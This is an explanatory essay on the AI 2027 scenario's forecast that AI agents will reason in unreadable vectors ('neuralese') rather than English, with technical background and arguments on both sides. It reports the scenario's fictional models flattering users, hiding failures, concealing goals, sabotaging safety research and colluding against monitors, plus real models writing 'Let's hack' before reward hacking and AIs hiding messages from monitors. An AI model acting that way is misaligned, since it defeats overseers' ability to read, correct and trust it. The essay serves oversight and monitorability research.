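# AI 2027 and the forecast that AI agents will stop reasoning in English

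## The scenario and the two pictures of an AI agent

*AI 2027* is a month-by-month scenario of how AI systems might overtake people, first at AI research and then at everything else. Daniel Kokotajlo, Scott Alexander, Thomas Larsen, Eli Lifland and Romeo Dean published it on April 3, 2025. Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, founded the AI Futures Project, the forecasting group behind the scenario. Lifland is a competitive forecaster, Larsen founded an AI policy group, and Dean was a Harvard student who had worked on AI policy. Alexander, a blogger, turned their material into a story. Millions of people have read the scenario, including US Vice President Vance, according to Rodriguez and Cox, who presented the group's 2026 follow-up, *AI 2040: Plan A*.

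Much of the press coverage of AI 2027 has been about its dates, but the scenario also forecasts how AI agents will work internally. In the scenario, the leading agents start to reason and remember in vectors, long lists of numbers that people cannot read, instead of written English in March 2027. A good deal of the plot depends on that change.

The story follows OpenBrain, a fictional American company whose rivals trail it by three to nine months. In late 2025 its public model is Agent-0, which took about 50 times as much computation to train as GPT-4. OpenBrain builds the next model, Agent-1, mainly to speed up AI research. By January 2027 the company is training Agent-2 almost continuously with reinforcement learning (RL) on tasks that include video games, coding problems and research. RL strengthens whatever behaviour led to a high score. Agent-3 follows in March and writes code better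 than OpenBrain's best engineers. Agent-4 arrives in September. It does AI research better than any human and has its own goals, which it hides from the company.

By then oversight has mostly failed. OpenBrain uses Agent-3 to watch Agent-4, but Agent-3 understands Agent-4's internal language no better than people understand Agent-3's. When researchers find signs that Agent-4 is sabotaging safety work, a committee of company and government representatives has to decide whether to keep using it, and the story branches on that decision.

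In the race ending, the committee votes 6–4 to carry on. Agent-4 designs a successor that serves its own interests, and in 2030 the AIs kill nearly everyone with biological weapons. In the slowdown ending, the committee votes 6–4 to slow down. OpenBrain cuts Agent-4's copies off from their shared memory, so they have to message each other in English. It catches them in contradictory lies and shuts them down. Then it builds Safer-1, a model that it forces to "think in English". Safer-1 is still misaligned, meaning its goals are not the ones its makers intended, but it cannot get far with its plans because people can read them. It is also slower than Agent-4, speeding up AI research 20-fold rather than 70-fold. Kokotajlo and colleagues therefore treat readable reasoning as safer but also as a handicap, and much of the dispute is about whether it is a handicap.

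The forecasters' most likely year for artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match human experts at nearly all mental work, was 2027. Their medians, the years by which they thought AGI more likely than not, were later. They were 2028 for Kokotajlo and 2031 for Lifland, according to the AI Futures Project's *Clarifying how our AI timelines forecasts have changed since AI 2027*. The medians were later because the forecasts have a long tail. No single later year looked as likely as 2027, but the many later years together held more than half of the probability. Alexander, in Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027*, suggested reading the story as an "80th percentile fast scenario".

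The website supports the story with appendices of numerical forecasts. Daniel Filan and Lifland discussed this structure in the AXRP interview *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* (2026). Individual plot details get much lower odds than the general direction. Lifland recalled giving maybe 10% or 20% to the particular goals the AIs end up with. The switch to vectors is also a plot detail, but it has its own date and technical argument, which make it easier to test than most.

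### How a language model produces text

A language model reads and writes tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary of perhaps 100,000. The model runs one forward pass to write each token. It turns every token of the text so far into a vector of several thousand numbers and sends these vectors up through a stack of layers. Each layer computes an update from the vectors it receives and adds the result to each vector. The running vector, called the residual stream, carries information from layer to layer. After the top layer, the model converts the last token's vector into a probability for every token in the vocabulary, and the software picks one. The software adds the new token to the end of the text, and the next forward pass starts again from the bottom layer.

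The model keeps some information from one token to the next. Nearly all leading models are transformers, in which a mechanism called attention lets each layer use what lower layers computed for earlier tokens. But information inside the network only moves up, from lower layers to higher ones. If a high layer computes something during one pass, the low layers in the next pass can use it only through the token that the model wrote.

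This limits serial depth, the number of computing steps, each depending on the one before, that a model can take before it must write a token. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (Korbak, Balesni and colleagues, 2025) concludes from this limit that any long enough chain of reasoning in a transformer must pass through written tokens at some point. Kokotajlo is one of the position paper's authors, and its signatories include people from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind.

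### A worked example

The AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt tests models on generated arithmetic problems such as this one, where // means "divide and round down":

(77 − −56) − (−65 − (((−35 × 23) // 30) × −68))

There are six operations. One of them, 77 − −56 = 133, needs nothing from the others, so a model can do it alongside them. The other five form a chain:

1. −35 × 23 = −805
2. −805 // 30 = −27
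3. −27 × −68 = 1,836
4. −65 − 1,836 = −1,901
5. 133 − −1,901 = 2,034

If the model has to answer in one forward pass, line 2 cannot start until some layer has finished line 1, and line 3 has to wait for line 2. Every operation uses up layers. If the layers run out before line 5, the model still has to output a token, which will be something like a guess.

Now suppose the model can write down intermediate results. It writes "−805", then reads that number in at the bottom layer on the next pass, so it can use all its layers for the division. However long the problem gets, the model only has to do one small operation in each stretch of text.

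Greenblatt measured the difference in *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats* (2025). Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 got about 46% of these arithmetic problems right when it had to answer at once. On a separate set of 907 mostly easy competition maths problems, it got 45% right when it answered at once and 90.6% when it could first write out up to 12,000 tokens of reasoning.

However, the same tests show that newer models can do much more in an immediate answer than older ones. GPT-4, from 2023, scored only 10.5% on the arithmetic. Opus 4.5's score on the competition problems also rose from 45% to 51% when the prompt included meaningless filler, such as the numbers from 1 to 300, before the answer. Filler tokens carry no intermediate results, so they cannot lengthen the chain of sequential steps. They presumably help because they give the model more positions at which to compute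 in parallel.

*Chain of Thought Empowers Transformers to Solve Inherently Serial Problems* (Li et al., 2024) gives a mathematical version of the argument for transformers with a fixed number of layers and fixed numerical precision. If such a model answers immediately, it can only solve problems in a class called AC⁰, which are the problems that logic circuits of a fixed depth can solve no matter how long the input is. If it can first write T intermediate steps, it can solve anything that a circuit of T logic gates can solve, provided the size of its vectors grows with the logarithm of the input length. The proof shows that suitable weights exist, but training might never find them. When the researchers trained models on serial problems such as repeated squaring, however, writing out the steps greatly improved accuracy, especially in models with few layers.

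### Why people want to read the reasoning

A model's chain of thought is the text it writes for itself before it answers or acts. At first users got it by telling the model to think out loud, which improved its answers. Companies now train for it with reinforcement learning (RL). The model writes a chain of thought and then attempts a task whose result a program can check, such as a maths problem with a known answer or code that must pass tests. Training adjusts the model's weights to make the kind of text that came before a correct answer more likely. In the basic form of this method, nobody grades the chain of thought itself.

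That omission is useful for safety. Training can penalise answers that look dishonest, and the model may then simply learn to give answers that look honest. The chain of thought has been under no such pressure, so, as Korbak and colleagues argue, it can show intentions that the answer hides. Often it does. Models that were about to exploit a flaw in their scoring have written "Let's hack" first. An automated monitor can read along and flag such passages, and people can then review them or block the action. OpenAI caught misbehaviour this way while training a new model, as Hashim (2026) recounts in *What’s neuralese and why is everyone so concerned about it?*

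How far anyone can rely on reading a model's reasoning depends on whether the model needs to write it down or merely tends to. Planning a sophisticated cyberattack probably takes more serial steps than a forward pass allows, so some of the planning has to appear in the text. But a harmful act that takes little thought might leave no trace in the text.

Even on hard tasks, the architecture guarantees only that the model writes something, not that people can understand it. A model could in principle use English words in private senses. Korbak and colleagues think current models mostly do not, because they learned human writing habits from the text they were trained on before RL. They also list heavier RL training among the things that could weaken those habits. The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, has a similar worry. Its *FMF Issue Brief on Chain of Thought Monitorability*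 (2026) describes readable reasoning as a fragile window that technical and commercial pressures could close.

### Text in a scaffold, or vectors inside a network

In a talk, *Chain of Thought Monitorability for AI Safety* (2025), Tomek Korbak, then at OpenAI, said that around 2015 people in the field expected agents to be built from neural networks that reason in high-dimensional vector spaces. Supervisors would have seen what such agents did, but not their goals or plans. Instead, the field developed models that learn from human language and then reason in it before they act, which Korbak called luck. AI 2027 in effect forecasts that this luck will not last, because agents will stop reasoning in English.

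We can see what would change by comparing how each kind of agent would find and fix the same bug in a large program.

In the first picture, the agent is a language model inside a scaffold, the software that gives the model tools, stored notes, instructions and copies of itself to work with. The model writes out what it suspects, runs a test through the scaffold, reads the result and continues reasoning in writing. It saves a note that the fault seems to be in the code that handles dates, and it might send a second copy a message in English asking it to check. If the job involves more text than the model can take in at once, the scaffold starts a fresh run and gives it the notes. A supervisor can read the reasoning, the notes and the messages, but not the computation inside each forward pass, which is short.

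In the second picture, long RL training has produced an agent that doesn't need to write any of this down. It carries its reasoning from step to step in internal vectors, which people in the field call neuralese. *A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought* (2025) treats this as an alternative way to get more computing steps without the constraint of staying in language. The agent's long-term memory also consists of vectors, and in AI 2027 all the agents that work for one company, or in one type of job, can share a memory bank. The supervisor sees the tests the agent ran and the finished repair. To learn why the agent acted as it did, the supervisor has to either ask it for a summary and trust the answer, or try to decode the vectors with whatever tools exist.

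The two pictures differ on what carries an agent's thinking from one step to the next, and what carries its memory from one job to the next. Some earlier arguments about AI agents were about scaffolds versus reinforcement learning (RL). One side expected people to get capable agents by building clever software around language models, and the other expected end-to-end training to win. The agents of 2026 combine both approaches, since they are language models that companies have trained heavily with RL and run inside scaffolds. More RL therefore does not by itself confirm AI 2027, and the continued use of scaffolds does not refute it, because an agent that thinks in vectors would still need tools and instructions.

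An agent could reason in vectors and still keep its notes in English, or the other way round. The amount of reasoning hidden between tokens can also vary. Recurrent depth, which OpenAI reportedly used in GPT-6 Astra, runs the same layers several times before each token, so the model does more computation between tokens but still writes them. Redwood Research's *An operationalization of opaque serial depth* (2026) builds on a Google DeepMind proposal to measure this by the longest chain of computation that passes through no readable token. By that measure, every language model does some of its reasoning out of sight, and the forecast is that the hidden stretches will become very long.

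Kokotajlo and colleagues do not treat this as certain. They say the first AIs to automate AI research may still think in mostly faithful English, and that the scenario would then be "importantly different and more optimistic".

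## The case that agents will stop thinking in English

In AI 2027, AIs already do much of OpenBrain's research by the time its agents switch from English to vectors. From January 2027, OpenBrain trains Agent-2 on synthetic data and billions of dollars' worth of recordings of people doing long tasks. It also trains Agent-2 almost continuously with RL. Agent-2 never really finishes training, because each day OpenBrain updates its weights using data that the previous day's version generated. By March, copies of Agent-2 fill three huge datacenters just to produce this data. Thousands of other copies work as researchers and help OpenBrain make the two breakthroughs that go into Agent-3.

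Kokotajlo and colleagues call one of them "neuralese recurrence and memory". After each forward pass, Agent-3 feeds its residual stream back into its early layers, so results from later layers can reach the early ones without going through a token. AI 2027 compares an ordinary language model to a person with short-term memory loss who has to keep writing things down to know what is going on. Agent-3 can remember without writing things down. It also has the vector memory banks described earlier, some of which it uses only for a single task.

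The other breakthrough is a better form of iterated distillation and amplification (IDA), a way for a model to learn from its own most expensive work. It repeats two steps:

1. **Amplification.** OpenBrain spends far more computation than usual on getting good answers from the current model. It might let the model think for longer, use tools or consult other copies, or run many attempts and keep the best.
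2. **Distillation.** OpenBrain trains a new model to reach the same results faster and with less computation. It then amplifies the new model, and so on.

DeepMind's Go program AlphaGo learned this way. It searched through possible moves to amplify its play, and RL trained the network to play well with less search. Early versions of IDA also work on maths and coding, where a program can check the answer. In the scenario, models have become better at judging less clear-cut things, such as the quality of a report. This lets IDA work on many more tasks.

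IDA would make a model's reasoning harder to follow even without neuralese. OpenBrain repeatedly trains Agent-3 to reach in a single step conclusions that previously took it a lot of thinking. A model trained this way would write down less of its reasoning, even if everything it wrote was in English.

### What the overseers lose

Once Agent-3 thinks in vectors, OpenBrain's researchers have to ask it to summarise its thoughts, because their tools for decoding the vectors are limited. A summary is another output, and Agent-3 has learned to make its outputs look good. It flatters users, covers up failures and uses statistical tricks to make weak results look exciting. Honesty training reduces these incidents, but the safety team can't tell whether Agent-3 has become more honest or better at lying. An accurate record of its reasoning would help them find out.

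Agent-4 has the same basic design as Agent-3 but much more training after the initial phase. Agent-3 can't read Agent-4's internal language, so the evidence against Agent-4 is indirect. Probes, detectors trained on examples of bad behaviour, suggest that Agent-4 often thinks about deception and AI takeover. Agent-4 also gets better at some safety research when Agent-3 adds noise to its network, as if it had been putting effort into sabotage. But the probes sometimes give false alarms, and nobody has a plan written by Agent-4 to show the committee.

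In the race ending of AI 2027, nobody regains the ability to read the models' reasoning. Weaker AIs can read most of the research that Agent-4 produces, and they flag some of its lies. Agent-4 gives needlessly confusing explanations when people ask for them. Its successor, Agent-5, runs as 400,000 copies that share one memory bank. OpenBrain still uses Agents 2, 3 and 4 to monitor Agent-5, but the first two are obsolete and Agent-4 is colluding with it.

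In the slowdown ending of AI 2027, copies of the AI first go back to communicating with each other in English. Weaker models can then read every message, and the alignment team uses the lies they find to train a lie detector. OpenBrain then builds Safer-1, which thinks in English and is trained without grading its thoughts on how nice they look. This stops Safer-1 from plotting. It also lets the team try different training environments, read the resulting chains of thought to see which of the intended goals took hold, and use what it learns to build Safer-2, which has the goals its makers intended.

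But even here English is temporary, because Safer-3 goes back to an architecture like Agent-4's. People can't read its reasoning. Safer-2 can, which is a demanding assumption given that Agent-3 couldn't read Agent-4's vectors despite thinking in vectors itself. Alexander's *My Takeaways From AI 2027* (2025) gives a simpler version, in which companies accept weaker models and stick with English. Alexander thinks neuralese is good for capabilities but "dooms alignment", partly because researchers could no longer monitor what AIs tell each other. As a possible way out, Alexander mentions that the technology behind neuralese might also provide interpreters too simple to plot.

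### How much a vector can carry

The main technical argument for why a company would give up readable reasoning is about how much information a model can pass from one step to the next.

Picking one item out of 100,000 takes log₂(100,000) ≈ 16.6 yes-or-no choices, so a token from a vocabulary of that size carries at most 16.6 bits. That is about the size of a single number in the model's residual stream. For a vector of 8,000 sixteen-bit numbers:

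- 8,000 × 16 = 128,000 bits
- 128,000 ÷ 16.6 ≈ 7,700

So the vector can hold about 7,700 times as much information as the token. AI 2027 gives a more cautious estimate of potentially "over 1,000 times".

However, this ratio compares capacities, and we can infer little from it about how much information a model would use. In the arithmetic problem from the previous section, the model needs to carry −805 from one operation to the next. A few tokens can do that, and another 127,000 bits wouldn't help. A model can also write many tokens, so it doesn't have to fit a thought into one. Attention already carries vectors from earlier passes to later ones, though only upwards through the layers.

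Each vector that a model feeds back gives it one more forward pass, just as each token it writes does, and that pass has no more sequential steps. A chain of thought in English therefore already gets around the limit on serial depth. If neuralese is better, it must be because the extra capacity of a vector holds something useful that is slow or awkward to write down. One candidate is a set of alternatives, because a vector could keep several options open, whereas the software picks one option and drops the rest when a model writes a token.

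### The Coconut experiment

The scenario's evidence that this can work is an experiment at Meta. *Training Large Language Models to Reason in a Continuous Latent Space* (Hao, Sukhbaatar and colleagues, 2024) introduced a method called Coconut, short for "chain of continuous thought", using GPT-2, a small language model from 2019. In latent mode, the model takes its final vector back in as the next input instead of converting it into a token. After a fixed number of these steps, it returns to ordinary text and gives its answer.

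GPT-2 had to learn this gradually. The researchers first trained it on problems with written reasoning. They then replaced the first written step with one or two vector thoughts, then the first two steps, and so on until no written reasoning was left. The training rewarded the vectors only for helping the model predict what came after, not for reproducing the missing text.

They tested the method on GSM8k, a set of grade-school maths problems, and on two sets of logic puzzles, ProntoQA and ProsQA. A ProsQA puzzle gives the model a web of statements of the form "every X is a Y", with made-up words for X and Y and many distracting branches, and the model has to find the chain that leads to the right conclusion. These are the percentages of correct answers:

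| Method | GSM8k | ProntoQA | ProsQA |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Written reasoning | 42.9 | 98.8 | 77.5 |
| Coconut | 34.1 | 99.8 | 97.0 |
| Coconut's training, with pause tokens instead of vectors | 24.1 | 100.0 | 96.6 |
| Coconut's training, with no intermediate thoughts | 21.6 | 99.9 | 95.5 |
| Trained to answer at once | 16.5 | 93.8 | 76.7 |

Nearly all of the gain on ProsQA, from 77.5% with text to 97.0% with vectors, came from the staged training and not from feeding vectors back. The model did almost as well with the pause tokens in the third row, which are identical markers that carry no result from one step to the next. It also scored 95.5% with nothing between the question and the answer. Hao and colleagues suggest that computing capacity may not be the bottleneck on these puzzles.

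On GSM8k the vectors did matter. Coconut scored ten points higher than the pause tokens but almost nine points lower than written reasoning. It used about 8 tokens and vectors per problem, compared with 25 tokens for written reasoning, so it might be a good choice for someone who has to use as little compute as possible.

The experiment also gave some evidence that vectors can keep alternatives open. The researchers made the model switch back to text after one or two vector thoughts and looked at the probabilities it gave to possible next steps. On one puzzle, after one thought, it gave its highest probability, 0.33, to a concept called "lempus". After two, it gave 0.87 to "rorpus", which lies on a different branch. The model had apparently kept several branches open and chosen later, a bit like a search that explores all the nearby options before going deeper.

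Coconut still depended on human-readable reasoning for its training. When the researchers skipped the gradual stages and trained the model directly on vector thoughts, it got 14.4% on GSM8k, slightly worse than a model trained to answer at once. The vectors were also partly readable. When the researchers decoded the first vector thought on a maths problem, it often corresponded to intermediate values in the calculation. But the model was small and the problems were short, so this is weak evidence about how readable a large agent's vectors would be.

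Later work has added other training methods, some theory and somewhat larger models. *Dynamics Within Latent Chain-of-Thought* (2026) describes CODI, a 2025 method in which a model that reasons in vectors learns from a teacher that reasons in text. The student is trained to get the right answer and to match the teacher's internal vectors at particular points. The study ran both CODI and Coconut on models of up to 4 billion parameters, still far smaller than leading models. Hao and colleagues cite 2025 work by Zhu and others, which showed that vector reasoning can be more efficient than text on certain tasks because one vector can encode several paths at once. That supports the idea behind the bandwidth argument, but only for tasks of that kind.

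### Why companies had not adopted it, and what was supposed to change

When AI 2027 came out, its forecasters believed that no leading company had put neuralese into its best models. They thought this was because neuralese makes training inefficient and improves performance only slightly.

Most language-model training uses text that already exists. Suppose the text is "This is an example". The model can practise predicting "is" from "This", "an" from "This is" and "example" from "This is an" at the same time, because the training software has every input in advance. With neuralese, the input at each position includes a vector that the model has to compute at the position before, so it must go through the text one token at a time. For a document of 4,000 tokens, one parallel pass becomes 4,000 passes in a row. The total arithmetic is about the same, but chips built to do many operations at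 once get much less of it done per second. Hao and colleagues ran into the same limitation on a small scale, when a problem with six vector thoughts needed seven passes in sequence.

This loss of parallelism is worst in pretraining, where a model learns to predict enormous amounts of text, and in later training on example answers. In RL the model already has to generate its own attempts one token at a time, so there is less parallelism to lose. A company could in principle pretrain a model normally and add neuralese afterwards. Kokotajlo and colleagues conjectured that companies hadn't done this because the gains were limited with the techniques of the time, partly because training after pretraining made up so little of the total.

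AI 2027 forecast that by April 2027, developers would have better techniques for training with neuralese, and a larger fraction of all training would come after pretraining. The trade-off would then look much better. The near-continuous RL on Agent-2 matters for the forecast because a company loses less by giving up parallel training when it spends more of its budget on RL.

This is a sensible account of the direction of the tradeoffs, but a much weaker argument for a particular date. Kokotajlo and colleagues don't estimate how large the performance gain would be, or what share of training would have to come after pretraining before neuralese was worth using. Coconut can't supply those estimates, since it did worse than text on the one test where feeding vectors back clearly helped. The forecast also depends on text having no large advantages of its own, which the opposing side disputes.

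The forecasters also consider other ways that events could unfold similarly. Companies might train models to think in artificial languages that are more efficient than English but hard for people to interpret. Or they might routinely train English chains of thought to look nice, and AIs might then learn to pass each other hidden messages in text that looks harmless to a monitor. In both cases the models would still write tokens, so the forecast about architecture would be wrong, but its main consequence for oversight would still follow. The scenario would change much more if models kept reasoning in mostly faithful English.

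### What other forecasters expected

In August 2025, the median forecast on Metaculus' *When will an AI model using neuralese recurrence be first released* (2025) was June 19, 2027, close to the scenario's date. The middle half of the distribution ran from September 2026 to September 2028. Only 13 people had made a forecast, though, and many of them had probably read the scenario, since the question uses AI 2027's term.

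Alexander's essay also led to a market on Manifold, a site where people bet play money on future events. Traders in *Will a SotA AI model be trained to think in "neuralese"* bet on whether this will happen by the end of 2030 to a state-of-the-art model used by millions of people. The probability was 86% in November 2025 and had fallen to 70% by February 2026. The market had only 22 traders, so one or two people could have caused most of that drop. It also defines "neuralese" broadly. Its creator said it would probably resolve to yes if people couldn't follow the model's thinking, even if the model had started out reasoning in intelligible English and drifted away during training.

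Another Manifold market, *By what date will at least one SOTA reasoning model use neuralese*, defines neuralese strictly by architecture. A model counts only if some of its internal activity can pass through part of the network an arbitrary number of times without becoming a token or another discrete state. Reasoning in unreadable text isn't enough, but a top model built like Coconut would count. In December 2025 the market's probability was 38% by the start of 2027, 50% by July 2027 and 87% by the start of 2030.

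Oddly, the strict market was higher than the broad one was two months later. Part of the difference may be that the strict market counts a model that a company uses only internally. But the strict market had just seven traders, so neither number deserves much weight. At most, the markets and Metaculus suggest that the small group following this question took the forecast seriously.

*OpenBrain's alignment strategy from the Slowdown Ending*, a LessWrong post from late 2025, makes the stronger claim that models reasoning in text probably can't become superhuman coders at all. Extrapolating from the length of software tasks that models could complete, the post estimates that a text-based superhuman coder would need about 5,000 trillion tokens of training text, and that developers could find far less. The first superhuman coder would therefore need neuralese or some other new architecture. The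 post relies heavily on signs of a slowdown in mid-2025, but that slowdown didn't last. In November 2026, the evaluator METR reported that these task lengths were doubling about every 3.6 months.

### What the AI 2027 team has forecast since

The team's later publications have mostly been about dates. The AI Futures Project's *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) moved Kokotajlo's median for an "Automated Coder" from late 2029 to mid-2028. This milestone is the point at which a leading AI company would rather lay off all its software engineers than stop using AI to write software. *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026) shortened the group's timelines slightly again. The definition of an Automated Coder doesn't depend on whether the AI thinks in English or in vectors, so a new date for it isn't a new forecast about neuralese.

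The AI Futures Project's 2026 scenario, *AI 2040*, doesn't supply one either. It is explicitly "a recommendation, not a prediction", so any choice in it about how AIs should reason is evidence of what the group wants companies to do, not what it expects them to do.

In AI 2027, it takes thousands of automated researchers to make neuralese work, so if AI research is automated later than in the story, neuralese would probably come later too. For much of 2026, the group's median forecasts put that automation later than the story does. Then its "Q3.5 Timelines Update" of November 2026 shortened them sharply. Everyone who wrote it now thinks that AI able to replace the best human AI researchers will probably arrive in 2027, unless people deliberately slow development a lot.

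## The case that models reasoning in text stay competitive

*13 Arguments About a Transition to Neuralese AIs* (2025), by Rauno Arike of the AI safety research group Aether, collects the main arguments about whether AIs will switch to neuralese, six for and seven against. AI 2027 relies on two of the six, that text can carry only limited information and that companies spend a growing share of their compute on training after pretraining. Arike had no confident opinion, but was slightly more optimistic about today's transformers than the forecast from a prediction market created by the AI safety researcher Fabien Roger. That forecast was a 47% chance that early transformative AIs would reason mainly in text.

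Arike also adapted a limit from Roger to separate the two kinds of reasoning. A model still reasons in text if information never goes through more than 10,000 heavy serial operations, such as matrix multiplications, without passing through something people can understand, such as words. Roger's limit is 100,000. Qwen3-235B, a deep open model from 2025, has 94 layers with five such operations in each, so one forward pass takes 470. It would have to go through all its layers about 21 times before each token to cross Arike's limit. A model that repeats its layers a few times therefore still counts as reasoning in text.

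### Why training might keep models in English

According to Arike, James Chua argues that natural language is a strong local optimum for models to think in. A local optimum is a solution that any small change makes worse, even if a very different solution would be better. Pretraining text is full of reasoning that people wrote out step by step, and nobody has a comparable collection of reasoning in vectors. So when RL begins, a model can already reason in English and has had no practice reasoning any other way. A company could retrain it to reason in vectors, as the Coconut researchers did with GPT-2, but the retraining might cost more than the company saves by running a slightly more efficient model.

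A useful model also has to write emails, essays and thousands of lines of code. It has to translate its internal concepts if they are far from human ones, and it has less to gain from reasoning in vectors if they are close. One commenter on Arike's post, probably the alignment researcher Seth Herd, went further and called language "reason-complete", since people have spent a very long time making it complete and efficient. A model that reasons in language can still get faster by skipping steps.

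An experiment at Google DeepMind gives this some support. DiffusionGemma is a language model that drafts a whole block of tokens and revises it over many rounds, passing vectors as well as tokens from one round to the next. In *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?*, Engels, McDougall and colleagues (2026) reduced the information in each vector to the model's eight most likely tokens for that position. The model's scores on coding, maths and science tests didn't fall, so the discarded information apparently made no difference. However, DiffusionGemma forms these vectors by averaging the vectors for ordinary tokens, weighted by their probabilities, so the design pushes them towards words. The researchers warn that a different architecture, or a lot of RL that rewards only outcomes, could make a model's vectors much harder to read.

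The forecasters also answer the local-optimum argument by pointing to RL, since more RL can move a model further from its starting point. Arike says companies used to use about 100 times as much compute for pretraining as for later training. But xAI's 2025 announcement of Grok 4 seemed to imply that the two amounts were about equal for that model. RL might also work better on vectors. When a model reasons in text, RL has to work out which of thousands of tokens contributed to a good score. With vectors, training can in principle trace how each step affected the result and correct that step directly. When a commenter raised this point, Arike accepted it but noted that simple heuristics may also help identify which tokens contributed.

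A more intuitive reply, which Arike paraphrases from a report by Eric Drexler, is that it would be strange if the best language for a machine that can use rich vectors were "tokens that represent mouth noises". But Chua's argument requires only that English be hard to leave, not that it be the best language. That difficulty makes a switch for a small gain unlikely, but gives little reason to rule out a switch for a large one.

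Comparisons with people are inconclusive about whether reasoning needs words. Einstein reported that words seemed to play no role in the mechanism of thought, and some people say they have no inner monologue. Arike also cites a study that found no correlation between impaired inner speech and executive function, but it had only 11 patients. However, most people can't help thinking in words, and many write things down when a problem gets hard.

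### What people and models can do with readable text

Readable reasoning is useful even to a company that doesn't care about safety. When a model keeps failing at one part of a task, users who can read its reasoning may see that it misunderstood an instruction or cut a calculation short, and they can fix the prompt. Developers can find weaknesses the same way and design training to address them, which another commenter considered one of the stronger arguments against a switch. Arike adds that companies use visible reasoning to detect misuse, and that OpenAI's "deliberative alignment" trains models on reasoning traces. A reader commenting on *Reflections on Neuralese*, a LessWrong post about Coconut, hoped that even people who care only about capabilities would keep readable reasoning because it is "mundanely useful".

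Reasoning in text might also help the model itself learn. One commenter on Arike's post sketched a training method that depends on text. A model would reread its finished reasoning to find the source of a mistake or a faster route to a correct answer. It would then insert a remark such as "Ah I made a mistake" at the right place and continue from there. If the new attempt went better, the company would train the model on the edited version. This could teach the model more than ordinary RL, which mostly makes whole successful attempts more likely. The commenter said the details were probably wrong, and neither the comment nor Arike's reply cites an experiment.

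Text may also be more reliable over long chains of reasoning. When a model writes "−27", it rounds its internal state to a symbol, and the next step starts from exactly that symbol. With vectors, a small error can carry over from one step to the next and grow. A model can also pass a note in English to a different model, an older version, a search tool or a person. Vectors are harder to share. In AI 2027's scenario, for example, Agent-3 can't read Agent-4's.

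But a model that thinks in vectors can still write. Kokotajlo and colleagues describe neuralese as "augmenting" Agent-3's written scratchpad, so presumably it can still make notes when they are useful. Its vector memories are detachable modules, which OpenBrain can suspend or erase. OpenBrain also keeps Agent-3 in-house, so no customer needs to debug a prompt. Arike thinks neuralese models might also learn to reflect on their own internal states, though this could be much harder than rereading text. So the usefulness of text is a good reason to expect agents to keep writing down some of their reasoning, but a weaker reason to expect them to write down all the important parts.

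### The cost of depth

Recurrence slows training in a way that more chips can't easily fix, because each extra layer a model has to go through adds time to every example, however many chips share the work. Arike points out that companies rarely let a training run go on for more than six months, because they want to use newer hardware and methods. If a company makes its model go through its layers ten times per example, each batch of examples takes at least about ten times as long, and the company can fit only a tenth as many batches into the six months. It could put more examples into each batch, but above a certain size, called the critical batch size, extra examples help very little.

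This trade-off between depth and latency adds to the loss of parallel training, which AI 2027 already concedes. Whether the trade-off rules out neuralese depends on whether a deeper model learns more from each example, which Arike leaves open. It also matters less in RL, which is already sequential. An attempt could even get shorter if vectors replace many of its tokens, as they did in Coconut, although Coconut's shorter attempts at maths problems were less accurate.

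Researchers have known since the 1990s that recurrence tends to make training signals unstable as they pass back through many steps. Arike argues that people have tried for so long to solve this that someone would probably have found an easy fix if there were one. When Arike wrote, no neuralese model worked at scale, and small tweaks to the transformer had failed, which suggested that a working model might need a very different architecture. A company would then have to redo much of the engineering it had already done for transformers, such as finding good scaffolds for coding agents.

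The forecasters were betting that this would change, and more than ten papers on recurrent language models had come out in the year before Arike's post. Some methods train the model on only the last few of its loops, which avoids much of the instability, while Coconut converts an ordinary model after pretraining, so it needs no recurrent pretraining. Quanta Magazine (2025) reported on two early models that reasoned better and more efficiently than their standard counterparts but were "still fairly basic". The loop that OpenAI reportedly built into GPT-6 Astra has since weakened the argument from past failure, although according to *What is neuralese?*, an essay from September 2026, the model still needs written reasoning to think well.

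Max Harms, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), expects AI to go about as badly as AI 2027 predicts, but doubted its forecast that agents would stop reasoning in English. In MIRI's *Thoughts on AI 2027*, Harms calls neuralese "very scary", both as an advance in capabilities and as a setback for alignment. But Harms thought training it efficiently would take an algorithmic breakthrough, and whether one would come in time was "a point of major uncertainty". Harms was much more confident that iterated distillation and amplification would "just happen". If it happens without that breakthrough, agents would get better at reaching conclusions in a few steps but would still write their longer chains of reasoning in text.

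Kokotajlo doesn't seem to think the breakthrough is close to certain either. *SE Gyges response to AI 2027*, a LessWrong post, quotes him putting the chance of a breakthrough such as neuralese or online learning at "Maybe like 8%/yr?" That figure covers any breakthrough that would lead to superhuman coders within a year or two, so it isn't an estimate for neuralese alone. A model could also use neuralese without becoming a superhuman coder.

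*My AI Predictions for 2027*, a rival forecast, predicts that language models will still reason in text in 2027, and that people will agree by then that these models are plateauing. Either prediction could be true without the other. AI agents improved quickly through 2026, so anyone who now expects reasoning in text to last needs to explain why it will keep working well as models improve.

### Are vectors strictly more powerful?

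One of Arike's arguments for neuralese is that in the limit it must outperform text-based reasoning, because a model that can also loop internally can do everything a text-based model can, and can use the loops whenever they are more efficient.

*A Formal Comparison Between Chain of Thought and Latent Thought*, by Kevin Xu and Issei Sato of the University of Tokyo, tests a closely related claim mathematically by comparing models that write out their intermediate steps with models that do all their intermediate work in vectors. Any calculation consists of operations, some of which need the results of others. A model that writes can do one operation per step, so it needs about as many steps as there are operations. A model that uses vectors can simultaneously do every operation whose inputs are ready, so it needs only about as many rounds as there are operations in the longest chain where each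 depends on the one before.

For example, suppose a model has to add 64 numbers in pairs:

- There are 32 + 16 + 8 + 4 + 2 + 1 = 63 additions, so writing takes about 63 steps.
- The longest chain has 6 additions, so vectors take about 6 rounds.

By contrast, vectors would save almost nothing on Greenblatt's arithmetic problem, because five of its six operations must be done one after another. Vectors help most when a problem splits into parts that a model can work on in parallel.

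In general, for an input of length n, a vector model with about (log n)ᵏ steps can solve exactly the problems in a class called TCᵏ. These are the problems that can be solved by reasonably small logic circuits of depth about (log n)ᵏ whose gates can also take majority votes. With the same number of written steps, a text-based model can solve only problems in TCᵏ⁻¹, the class one level down. Vectors therefore have a strict advantage if TCᵏ is larger than TCᵏ⁻¹, which the proof assumes.

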